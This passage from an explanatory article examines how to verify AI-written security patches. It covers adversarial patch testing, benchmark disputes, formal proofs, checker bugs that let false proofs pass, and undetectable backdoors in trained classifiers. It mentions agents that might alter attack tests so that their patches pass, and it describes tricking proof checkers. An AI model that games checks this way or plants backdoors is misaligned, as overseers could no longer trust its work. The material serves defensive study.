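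The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code with an older model in 2025. But among the patches that passed the automatic checks, 20% were wrong for the best combination and about 40% for the weakest, compared with 38% in 2025. So a patch from the weakest combination that passed the checks was no more likely to be correct than one from 2025.

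Of the 145 wrong patches that passed, 55 changed what the program was supposed to do, 38 fixed a symptom rather than the cause, and 28 added a check in the right place but made it too weak. Some patches had more than one fault. In one program, the vulnerable code relied on a length that an attacker could set, and many agents' patches still relied on it. Reviewers couldn't agree on whether another four patches were correct, which suggests that correctness is sometimes a matter of judgement.

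Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations may be luck. Its range of 20% to 40% is probably a better guide than PatchBench to ordinary memory faults and similar bugs, because nobody selected the vulnerabilities in Team Atlanta's test for being hard to patch. But the models it tested are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

### Attacking the patch

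Another way to test a patch is to have someone try to defeat it. Iranmanesh and colleagues automated this in P2Patch, which they presented in October 2026. One AI agent uses a description of the vulnerability to write a proof of concept, and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then looks for a bypass, an input that still exploits the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it finds one, the other agent must strengthen the patch. The cycle can run four times.

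A separate program runs every attack and records the result, so neither agent judges its own success. If the attacking agent weakens the product's code, or the patching agent deletes or alters the attacks, the program undoes the change.

When Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the patches and then attacked them, it found at least one bypass in 41 of 101 runs. In all 41, the patch had blocked the original proof of concept, so a maintainer who relied on replaying it would have had no warning. Three other models found bypasses in 31%, 35% and 47% of runs. These rates are hard to compare because each model attacked its own patches, so a low rate could mean either good patches or a weak attacker.

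Iranmanesh and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on the share of runs with a genuinely different bypass. Their program rejected exact repeats of earlier attacks but did not check whether a new input took a different route or only disguised the old one. This distinction hardly matters to a defender, because a patch is incomplete if any attack on the same vulnerability still works.

A result is harder to interpret when the attacker finds no bypass. The search is short, and in four runs the attacker was still finding bypasses when its rounds ran out. The patching agent has also seen every attack so far, so it may have tailored the patch to those attacks.

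The researchers therefore scored the final patches with 324 held-out tests, which they had written separately and kept from both agents until the repair was over. Each test covered a route that the official fix closes. For comparison, the researchers had the same model write patches in a single pass, with no proof of concept and no attacker. These single-pass patches blocked an average of 78.1% of the held-out routes for each vulnerability, compared with 84.7% for P2Patch's. P2Patch closed every tested route for 76 vulnerabilities, up from 65 with the single-pass patches.

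P2Patch produced no acceptable patch for three of the remaining 25 vulnerabilities. For most of the other 22, the final patch blocked every attack that the agent found and passed a review by two people, but it left open at least one attack route that the official fix closes and that the repair process had missed.

The gap was wider for LoopRepair, an earlier system that checks each patch against one crashing input. It reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. When Iranmanesh and colleagues ran their held-out tests, LoopRepair had closed every route for only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities they could score.

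In one case, a proof of concept made the repair narrower. The agent that saw it fixed a single route, while the agent that had only the general description fixed several. The attacker found no bypass for the narrow patch, so its flaw went unnoticed until the held-out tests revealed it.

The method costs an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single pass, but this is still far less than the cost of an engineer's time. Getting good held-out tests is harder for a maintainer, because somebody who understands the vulnerability has to write them and keep them hidden from the patching agent. Even then, the tests cover only the routes that this person thought of.

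### The dispute over 1Password's 26%

The difference between blocking an exploit and repairing a vulnerability also explains much of an argument that began in August 2026. Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six vulnerabilities in software including Linux and Chrome. They chose vulnerabilities that had become public only that spring, so the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes, and whose official fixes required substantial changes in several places.

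The researchers varied the instructions and the conditions, including whether a model could run the code. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix, which left 6,080 patches. Both models then graded every patch, and the researchers averaged the grades.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that 26.0% of the patches were graded clean, meaning they fixed the vulnerability without wrongly changing the program or making it less secure. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something unrelated, and 53.9% left it open, added a new vulnerability or both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation without removing the operation.

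Trail of Bits replied on 15 September in *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, pointing out that 22% of the attempts came from prompts that told the model to apply the wrong fix, and that in 36% the model was not free to build or run anything. Both models also ran at their default reasoning settings, below the highest available. The clean rate ranged from 3% to 60% across the six vulnerabilities, so the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of that average at about nine percentage points, which means the average for other vulnerabilities of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 40%.

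Trail of Bits analyzed 1Password's published data, looking only at attempts where the model could run code and had not been told to apply the wrong fix. Those attempts produced 3,067 patches, of which 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

The two percentages can both be right because they count different things. The 86% comes from replaying a proof of concept. The best PatchBench agents passed that kind of check 97% of the time but solved under 60% of the tasks. The models behind the 86% should also do well on it, because they were instructed to stop as soon as their patch defeated the exploit. Trail of Bits itself warns that blocking the exploit "does not establish a complete repair". It did not publish a clean rate for the same 3,067 patches, which would have been a more useful comparison.

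The 26% figure comes closer to measuring correct patches, but it covers only six difficult vulnerabilities and a mix of good and bad working conditions. The misleading prompts account for only a small part of the low score, because the clean rate rose only to 31% with accurate guidance alone. It fell to 15% with wrong information. The ban on running code may matter more, since the 31% probably still includes attempts made under that ban.

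The grading is a more serious weakness. The two models gave different grades to 36.8% of the patches. In a sample checked by human reviewers, a model grading its own patches chose the same category as the reviewers, out of five, in only 65.9% of cases. The grading was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. For one vulnerability, 8% of the verdicts penalised a change that the fix was supposed to make. The official fix for the Linux vulnerability contained a mistake that 248 of the AI's patches repeated, and the automatic grader caught it in only 24 of them. So it is hard to say whether better grading would raise or lower the 26%.

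Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, found arithmetic errors in 1Password's paper and complained that it described comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review". Wheeler notes that the paper clearly stated that it covered only complex vulnerabilities, but that news reports often left this out.

Several of the people involved have an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, and the 1Password study criticised one of the project's patches. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits and says all three of the study's authors did too. But anyone can check the main objections, because 1Password released all 6,480 patches and the software it used to produce and grade them.

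1Password has since revised its summary, and it updated the paper on 26 October. Without naming Trail of Bits, it concedes that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce". It defends them as plausible conditions for developers, who do use default settings, limit their spending and sometimes receive wrong information about a bug. That is a reasonable defence of including such conditions, but a single average over all of them is still hard to interpret. In the summary, 1Password does not respond to the criticism of the grading, but it suggests that the next question is whether stronger verification would change the results.

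A maintainer can't tell from the 26% or the 86% whether a person would have done better. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* makes this objection and adds that the first human fix was also defective on the only two projects in the study where one could be checked. Trail of Bits has more data on human repairs. Of the 2,265 vulnerabilities it reported to clients between 2024 and 2026, the clients' first fix failed to fully resolve 283 (12.5%). These developers knew their own software, had detailed reports and expected a review. They were also repairing whatever faults Trail of Bits had found, rather than six chosen for their difficulty, so the 12.5% can't be compared directly with 1Password's results.

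Trail of Bits also reports on its own AI-written patches. By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 of the changes it proposed under Patch the Planet and accepted 126, 33 of them only after security-related revisions. Trail of Bits then searched about 33,500 later changes to the same projects for signs of problems and found at least 15 bugs that its patches had introduced, none of them an exploitable vulnerability. Professional engineers supervised the agents and checked the results, so these figures are little evidence of how an agent would do alone.

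An agent and a human wrote separate fixes for one bug, a memory fault in the web server freenginx. The agent's patch, written under an engineer's direction, was the one 1Password's researchers had criticised. Trail of Bits accepts that it left one of three vulnerable paths open and introduced a new crash. The maintainer rejected it and wrote a fix that covered all three paths but introduced the same crash. The agent and the maintainer had both overlooked a problem that arose only when the server cleaned up after a request that had ended early. Replaying the original proof of concept would probably not have revealed this problem in either patch.

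## Showing that a patch does nothing else

If a patch added a line to Python's release tools that let an unlisted account upload files, it could still pass every test described so far, because none of them would log in as that account.

To show that a patch does nothing beyond fixing the vulnerability, the maintainer first has to state exactly what it may change. On inputs that trigger the vulnerability, the patched program should do only what the maintainer has agreed to, such as rejecting them or handling them safely. On every other input, it should behave exactly as the old program did.

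Behaviour here includes the result the program shows, every file it writes and every message it sends. An input is anything that can affect the program, including the date, the machine and what the program did earlier. The patched release tools should publish a file with an ordinary name exactly as they did before. If the name is dangerous, they should still publish the file under that name, but run no extra command.

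### Why passed tests can't establish absence

The argument that testing can't prove this claim has four premises:

1. The claim covers every input.
2. A test examines one input.
3. There are far more inputs than anyone can test.
4. The results on tested inputs don't determine what the program does on the rest.

The first two are true by definition, but the third depends on the program. If a function's only input is a single byte and nothing else affects it, 256 tests cover every case. If a behaviour depends on one particular 64-bit value, a tester running a billion trials a second needs about 585 years to be certain of finding it, and has about a one in 585 chance of finding it in a year.

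A million computers sharing the work would finish in about five hours, so a very large organisation could handle 64 bits. But each extra bit doubles the work. The same computers would need about 10^16 years for a 128-bit value, such as a 16-character file name.

The fourth premise is easier to dispute. Passed tests give some assurance about untested inputs only if any faults are accidental, and a maintainer can't assume that about an untrusted producer. A better objection is that the maintainer can read the code. Someone who sees that a function only adds quotation marks doesn't need to try it on every file name. The four premises therefore show that tests alone can't establish that a patch does nothing else, but leave open whether reasoning about the code can.

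### Rice's theorem

No tool can do this reasoning for every patch. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

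No tool can always tell whether a program ever sends a file to a stranger. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any calculation that sends nothing itself will finish. We would write a program that runs the calculation and then sends a stranger a file. The program sends the file only if the calculation finishes, so the tool's answer would reveal whether it does. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every calculation.

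The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. It also allows tools that sometimes answer "don't know" or reject some safe programs. A maintainer can work with a tool like that by turning down any patch it can't approve and asking for a simpler one. (Strictly, the theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, exhaustive search would eventually give an answer, but the arithmetic above shows how little that helps.)

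People have proved properties of some large programs. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert, a compiler for C, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of definitions and proof. seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

### Narrowing the question

Few maintainers can spend years on a proof, but they can reduce how much they have to check. They can start by keeping the patch short, so that a reviewer has few lines to explain. Even then, one wrong number can cause a failure in a distant part of the program, as it did in mruby.

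Restricting permissions limits what a patch can do even if nobody reads its code. If the function that adds quotation marks runs in a separate process with no access to files or the network, it can't upload anything, whatever its code or input, provided the operating system enforces the restriction correctly. But the release tools as a whole need permission to upload files, so restricting permissions can't stop them from uploading the wrong file.

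The maintainer can also run the old and new programs side by side and investigate every difference that the fix doesn't explain. This doesn't require listing the possible harms in advance, because the old program shows what should happen. The comparison covers only the inputs tested, and it can't reveal harm that both versions share.

A proof that the two programs behave identically would cover every input, but Rice's theorem rules out a general method for this too, and current tools soon hit practical limits. The programming blog post *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes an attempt to prove that fast, low-level versions of some functions behaved the same as simpler versions. The method worked for tiny functions, but neither the blogger nor several AI models could scale it to larger ones.

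Finally, the maintainer can reject any code that the repair doesn't need, even if it looks useful. That rule would have stopped OpenHands' 500,000-line change immediately. It doesn't catch harmful code within the necessary lines, such as a quoting function that skips one character. The maintainer also needs some understanding of the bug to apply the rule, since the right place for a fix may be far from the crash.

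Automated patching systems may not apply any such rule. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), the agent finishes as soon as its patch compiles, stops the original input from causing a crash, and passes the project's tests. The agent's instructions include guidelines on good fixes, but none of the three checks tests for unnecessary additions.

### Checking an answer without trusting its source

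For some problems, a receiver can check an answer without knowing anything about who produced it. Matrix multiplication is a simple example. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of computing. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks a claimed product without repeating the multiplication.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product, AB, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an untrusted producer supplies C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), in which the last number is wrong.

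The receiver picks a random column of zeros and ones, called r. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree. Here are all four possible choices:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
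| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

For a wrong product of any size, at least half of the choices of r reveal the error. If a number in C is wrong, switching r's entry for that number's column between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results in that number's row by exactly the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both before and after the switch. All the choices of r fall into pairs like this, and at least one of each pair reveals the error.

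A wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, so it passes all 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while 20 trials take about 60 million.

The receiver has to choose r at random after the answer arrives, because a producer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could get the wrong product in the example accepted. Choosing r this way gives the same guarantee against deliberate errors as against honest mistakes, and a maintainer would like the same for patches.

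Random tests of a patch don't give that guarantee, because a hidden behaviour may affect only one input in 2^64, whereas one wrong number in a matrix affects at least half of the possible trials. To get a comparable guarantee for software, the receiver needs more from the producer than the program.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed that the producer of a program should also supply a proof that it follows the receiver's safety policy. The receiver publishes this policy in advance, listing every operation the program may perform and the conditions for each. The receiver's own software then derives from the program's instructions a logical statement which, if true, means that the program obeys the policy. A small checker confirms that the supplied proof proves this statement.

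Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, since each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The receiver does not need to know who produced the program or check a signature. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the proof will usually fail the check, and if it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

In one of Necula's examples, an untrusted producer supplies a function, written in processor instructions, that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy allows the function to read only certain parts of memory and requires it to return a whole number. A valid proof shows that the function won't read anyone else's data, whatever list it is given. But a function that always returned zero would also satisfy the policy, because the policy doesn't require the sum to be right.

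A practical way to handle the claim that a patch does nothing else is to list what the program may do and forbid the rest. The maintainer still has to write this policy correctly, but no longer has to imagine every possible harm. For example, a policy for the release tools might allow only one upload command for each file on a list, with the file name passed as a single value. A line that let an unlisted account upload files would break this policy even if nobody had thought of that attack.

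The software that derives the logical statement must also be correct, because a bug in it could lead the receiver to check a proof of the wrong statement. In a later commercial version, this software had about 23,000 lines of C.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, remained rare because proofs took so much work. ImperialViolet, citing a retrospective on seL4, reports that proofs took about ten times as long as designing and writing the code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering.

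Such proofs have since come to require much less effort. In July 2026, several models needed about 20 minutes each to prove properties of a function that ImperialViolet had written for unpacking compressed files. The function builds a table, and the proofs show that for every valid input the table has the right size and no entry leads outside it. The official description of the file format includes only three test examples. The models had to rewrite part of the function to make the proofs easier, so anyone using this method on a patch has to review the rewritten version.

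*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar progress in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The system completed the proofs for 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in a standard collection.

*Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) applies the method to repairs. A model suggests a replacement for a suspicious line, and the system keeps it only if the verifier proves that the repaired program meets its specification. A patch that blocked only one proof-of-concept exploit would fail this check unless the specification covered only that exploit.

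The largest results are for software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points that testers already used for fuzzing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not have shown this.

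OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. These proofs would be very useful for showing that a patch has removed a memory fault, but much less useful for ruling out hidden behaviour, because a program can do something unwanted without crashing. They also apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, whereas most computers and phones use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions.

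Google DeepMind's November 2026 proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal cover more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved, among other things, that the code authenticates the people communicating and that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified compiled code.

AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a program checks them. People do have to trust another 26,000 lines, which state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. That is still a lot to review, and the proofs provide little assurance if those lines are wrong or the real processor behaves differently.

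Some AI-written proofs are about a simplified copy of a program rather than the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (2026), by Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, discusses an example. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic had a model restate some of Anthropic's software in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs, and got 16 proposed bug fixes. This is a good way to find bugs, but a proof about the copy applies to the original only if the two match.

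### Specifications that are too weak

Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns zero meets this specification, so the verifier accepts it, even though it returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7.

Many AI-written programs pass verification without any check that they do their task. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method for writing programs in Dafny. On 164 simple tasks, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed only basic facts, such as that the program would finish. The model was not at fault, because the example in its instructions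 had no postcondition either.

The researchers also tested their own system, which makes every program refer to a separate specification. Of the programs that passed its checks, 11.5% on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. If the tests were right, most of the failing programs probably had specifications that didn't capture the task. Testers can catch some weak specifications by turning them into runnable checks and feeding them wrong answers. For example, a specification that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is too loose. The testers still have to think of suitable wrong answers.

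Specifications written by people can also be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a collection of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications. They judged 80 of the specifications to be arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. For another 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning. Many of the specifications were too permissive, which could leave room for hidden behaviour. For example, some let the program do anything when given an input outside the expected range.

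The AI systems in the same audit were good at writing proofs. They solved up to 59 of the 161 problems by CLEVER's own standard, compared with one problem in the original evaluation a year earlier. They solved up to 96% of the problems with sound starting material. So for small programs, writing the right specification now seems harder than proving that a program meets it.

A specification can also be right and still cover too little. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then unpacking it gives back the original. This theorem alone doesn't rule out a program that leaves every file unchanged, and it doesn't cover damaged or malicious files from other programs.

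*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. An AI agent ran over 105 million tests and found no memory faults in the program's own code. However, it found that the part that opens archives could crash because it didn't check the sizes stated in the file. It also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The result is impressive for the proved code, but both bugs were outside what the proofs covered.

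### Trusting the checker

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In July 2026, the Lean project (2026) fixed a bug in its kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid. A malicious program could have made the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. An honest producer would be very unlikely to trigger the bug, but anyone who accepts proofs from untrusted producers has to consider it.

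Running a second, independently written checker helps. One called nanoda did not have the July bug, but the researcher who found that bug showed that a single false proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. A later kernel bug was worse because, according to Lean's release notes, nanoda accepted the same false proof. This was a common-cause failure, in which checks fail together because they share a weakness. The Lean project believes that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have the flaw.

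Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that didn't need a faulty kernel. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which means also trusting the compiler. For one text operation, the compiled code gave a different result from Lean's logical definition, and Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" the theorem. Lean has since fixed the mismatch. A receiver could have spotted the problem by having Lean list the proof's assumptions, which included the one about compiled code. Anyone accepting proofs from an AI should therefore check that list and reject any proof that relies on assumptions they haven't agreed to.

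### When the artifact is a trained model

Some security tools use a classifier, a trained model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide whether a file is malicious. Nobody can go through the model's parameters and ask what each is for, as a reviewer does with the lines of a patch.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no test will find in a feasible amount of time. Anyone who holds the secret key can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

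Two proofs show that a classifier can contain a backdoor that a tester can't detect. The first applies to any classifier when the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, the tester can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. In the second, the tester can examine the whole model and its training data and still can't tell whether it has a backdoor. This proof covers only certain simple training methods, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient procedure. Researchers widely believe assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.

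The second version therefore does not show that a tester with full access to a large language model must fail. Neither version makes every backdoor undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably leave detectable traces, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws a similar distinction.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. A trainer could prove that it had followed an agreed training procedure, including a fair choice of random numbers. The proof takes much more computing than the training alone, and this approach is far harder to apply when the customer relies on the trainer to design the procedure. The customer could instead train the model a little further, but the researchers showed that one of their backdoors survives this. Adding random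 noise to each input can work if the customer knows how much an attacker may alter an input, though an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) answers the original result more directly by proving that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method works when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern, such as one close to a linear function. The difference between malicious and harmless files is probably not that simple. A defender who doesn't trust the trainer can avoid this particular risk by training the classifier in-house or by using detection rules that people can read.

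## Review by people and by other AI systems

A person can read a ten-line patch and ask what each line is for, which nobody can do with the parameters of a trained classifier. Suppose the patch to Python's release tools is described as adding quotation marks around file names, but one of the changed lines deals with who may upload files. A reviewer who compares the description with the change would probably notice the extra line before working out what it does.

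Reviewers can also judge whether a fix makes sense. In the mruby case, a reviewer who knew that the compiler was supposed to pack long argument lists would have asked why the virtual machine was receiving an unpacked one.

### The "hypocrite commits"

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed fixes to the Linux kernel under false names to see whether reviewers would stop them. They called these "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change recorded in a project's history). They had not asked the kernel developers for permission.

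The researchers sent five patches from two invented accounts, according to an article from the Linux news site LWN that destinyland quotes in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary bug fix sent from the wrong account by mistake. Another was meant to contain a bug, but the researchers got the bug wrong and the patch was valid. The other three were flawed, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had spotted the planted bug.

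The researchers and the kernel developers disagreed about whether the experiment exposed weaknesses in patch review. Lu claimed on his home page that it had "demonstrated weaknesses in the patching process", as Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) said they pointed out the bug and supplied a proper fix as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good. If so, some of the flawed patches may have gone no further only because the researchers stepped in. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, investigated and found that reviewers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch. It concluded that the review process had worked as intended, according to *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* (Sharma,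 2021).

Three patches are too few to support either conclusion. Even if reviewers had found all three bugs unaided, a process that misses 63% of such patches would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Ignoring a patch keeps it out of the kernel without showing that anyone could have found the flaw.

The board's re-examination of older patches is much better evidence. It covered 435 commits associated with the university, nearly all of which the kernel had accepted in the ordinary way. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the breakdown:

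| Result of the re-examination | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

Reviewers had let through at least 64 faulty patches, about 15% of the total, from people who were trying to help and had not tried to hide the faults. When the board looked, 39 of the faults were still there. Not all of the faults were security holes, and the rate may be unusual because many of the patches came out of research on bug-finding tools.

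The re-examination began with a misunderstanding. On 6 April 2021, Aditya Pakki, another Minnesota researcher, sent the kernel a poor patch based on the output of an experimental analysis tool. One developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the stable versions of the kernel, took the patch for another experiment, told maintainers to reject the university's patches by default and prepared to undo 190 earlier ones. The reviewers were right that the patch was bad but misjudged the intent behind it. The April patches were an honest effort, as the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) maintains and the board accepted. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, asked on the mailing list whether the community now owed the university an apology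 too.

Undoing all 190 patches would have brought back many real bugs, so developers had to review the removals as well. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that over 80 people took part and that Kroah-Hartman reverted 37 patches. Removing everything a suspect AI wrote could likewise bring back real bugs, so those removals would need review too.

Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper because they had experimented on the kernel community without its consent. Some of the paper's recommendations were still sensible, including better automatic tests for patches and more maintainers for open-source projects. The board recommended that an experienced developer check the university's patches before the kernel's maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' engineers now do the same for AI-written patches in Patch the Planet.

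### How people judge AI-written patches

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant chose the better of two patches, written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for each of four real vulnerabilities in open-source Java programs. They knew that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests, but not that AI had written them. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again.

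When the researchers labelled a participant's chosen patch as written by an AI, the participant switched to the other patch in 17% of cases, compared with 6% when they labelled it as written by a person. The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in two of 28 cases under each label, but 28 cases per label are too few to show that they were unbiased.

The researchers had checked all eight patches beforehand and judged them correct, so the experiment measured what reviewers prefer, not whether they can spot a flaw. The preferences are still a little worrying. Participants mentioned security in 45% of their explanations and ease of understanding in 36%. At the end, 82% of them agreed that the comments in the patches had influenced their decisions. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect what the program does. The producer of the patch writes them,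 and a model that has misunderstood a bug can still explain its wrong fix clearly.

The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, and the students in 49%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have trusted the earlier testing and focused on other qualities. Trusting the testing was safe in this experiment but wouldn't be in real work, where many patches that pass the automatic checks are still wrong.

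Some participants barely read the patches. The researchers discarded 26 of 119 responses because the participants got most of the attention checks wrong, which were simple questions such as the name of a newly added method. The participants were mostly students who had volunteered partly for extra marks, so the proportion may not apply to maintainers. But a project that receives a one-word approval can't easily tell whether the reviewer read the patch.

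A smaller experiment looked at people who use an AI while repairing code themselves. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) planned a study of 60 freelance developers and reported a pilot with eight PhD students. Each student repaired two vulnerable Python programs alone and two with the help of GPT-4o mini, with 20 minutes for each program. The students could run one set of tests as often as they liked, but the researchers kept a second set of security tests hidden until the end.

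With the AI's help, 8 of 16 repairs passed all the tests, compared with 7 of 16 without it. The average time fell from 15.6 to 13.8 minutes, but seven assisted sessions ran out of time, compared with five unassisted ones. The researchers had expected the AI to produce more "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the vulnerability open. There were only two in the 32 attempts, both by students working without the AI. Two cases would fall in the same group by chance about half the time, so the pilot can't show whether AI help makes fake fixes more or less common.

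The students told the researchers that they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, so they relied on the AI and hardly checked its answers. A warning might not have helped much. Biolo and colleagues cite an experiment by Serafini and others in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT set up to recommend an insecure method, and warnings did not overcome their reliance on it.

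### The effort of checking

Many developers believe that checking a complex patch takes as much understanding as writing one. In a comment on Edge's article about the Minnesota affair, wtarreau argued that a reviewer has to repeat the analysis behind a patch to verify that it fixes a real problem. If everyone in the chain had done that, he wrote, Linux would barely have got past version 1.2.

The claim is roughly true of approving a patch, at least when the reviewer has only the code and a description. To approve the correct mruby fix, a reviewer had to know how the compiler and the virtual machine both count arguments, and writing the fix required the same knowledge. But a reviewer can reject a patch after finding one flaw, as the kernel developers did with the April 2021 patch. The producer can also make approval easier by supplying evidence that the reviewer can check mechanically, such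 as a proof.

People can also need very different amounts of time to gain the same understanding. A maintainer who has worked on a program for ten years already has most of it, whereas an outside reviewer may need days to acquire it. Neither experiment timed people writing a fix and checking the same fix, so the claim remains plausible but unmeasured. The PhD students mostly stopped checking, rather than checking more slowly, which suggests that other reviewers who lack the understanding may do the same.

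Maintainers' time is therefore the main limit on human review. If each of the roughly 4,460 unpatched vulnerabilities in Anthropic's November count needs one patch, maintainers will have to review ten times as many changes as in the Minnesota re-examination, which took more than 80 developers. This averages six or seven patches for each of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list, but the vulnerabilities are unlikely to be spread evenly. Maintainers also have other work, and Anthropic is only one of several organisations sending them reports.

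Overwork also affects whom a maintainer trusts. The maintainer of XZ Utils was short of time when he accepted help from the person who later added the backdoor.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

AI reviewers could reduce maintainers' workload. A model can read every line of a hundred patches without getting tired and compare each patch with its description. The protection it adds depends partly on how many flaws it misses and partly on whether the other reviewers miss the same ones.

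Suppose a project receives 1,000 flawed patches and each of two reviewers misses 20% of them. The first reviewer misses 200. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, the second misses 20% of those 200, so 40 patches (4% of the total) get past both. If their errors are correlated and the second misses half of those 200, 100 patches (10%) get past both.

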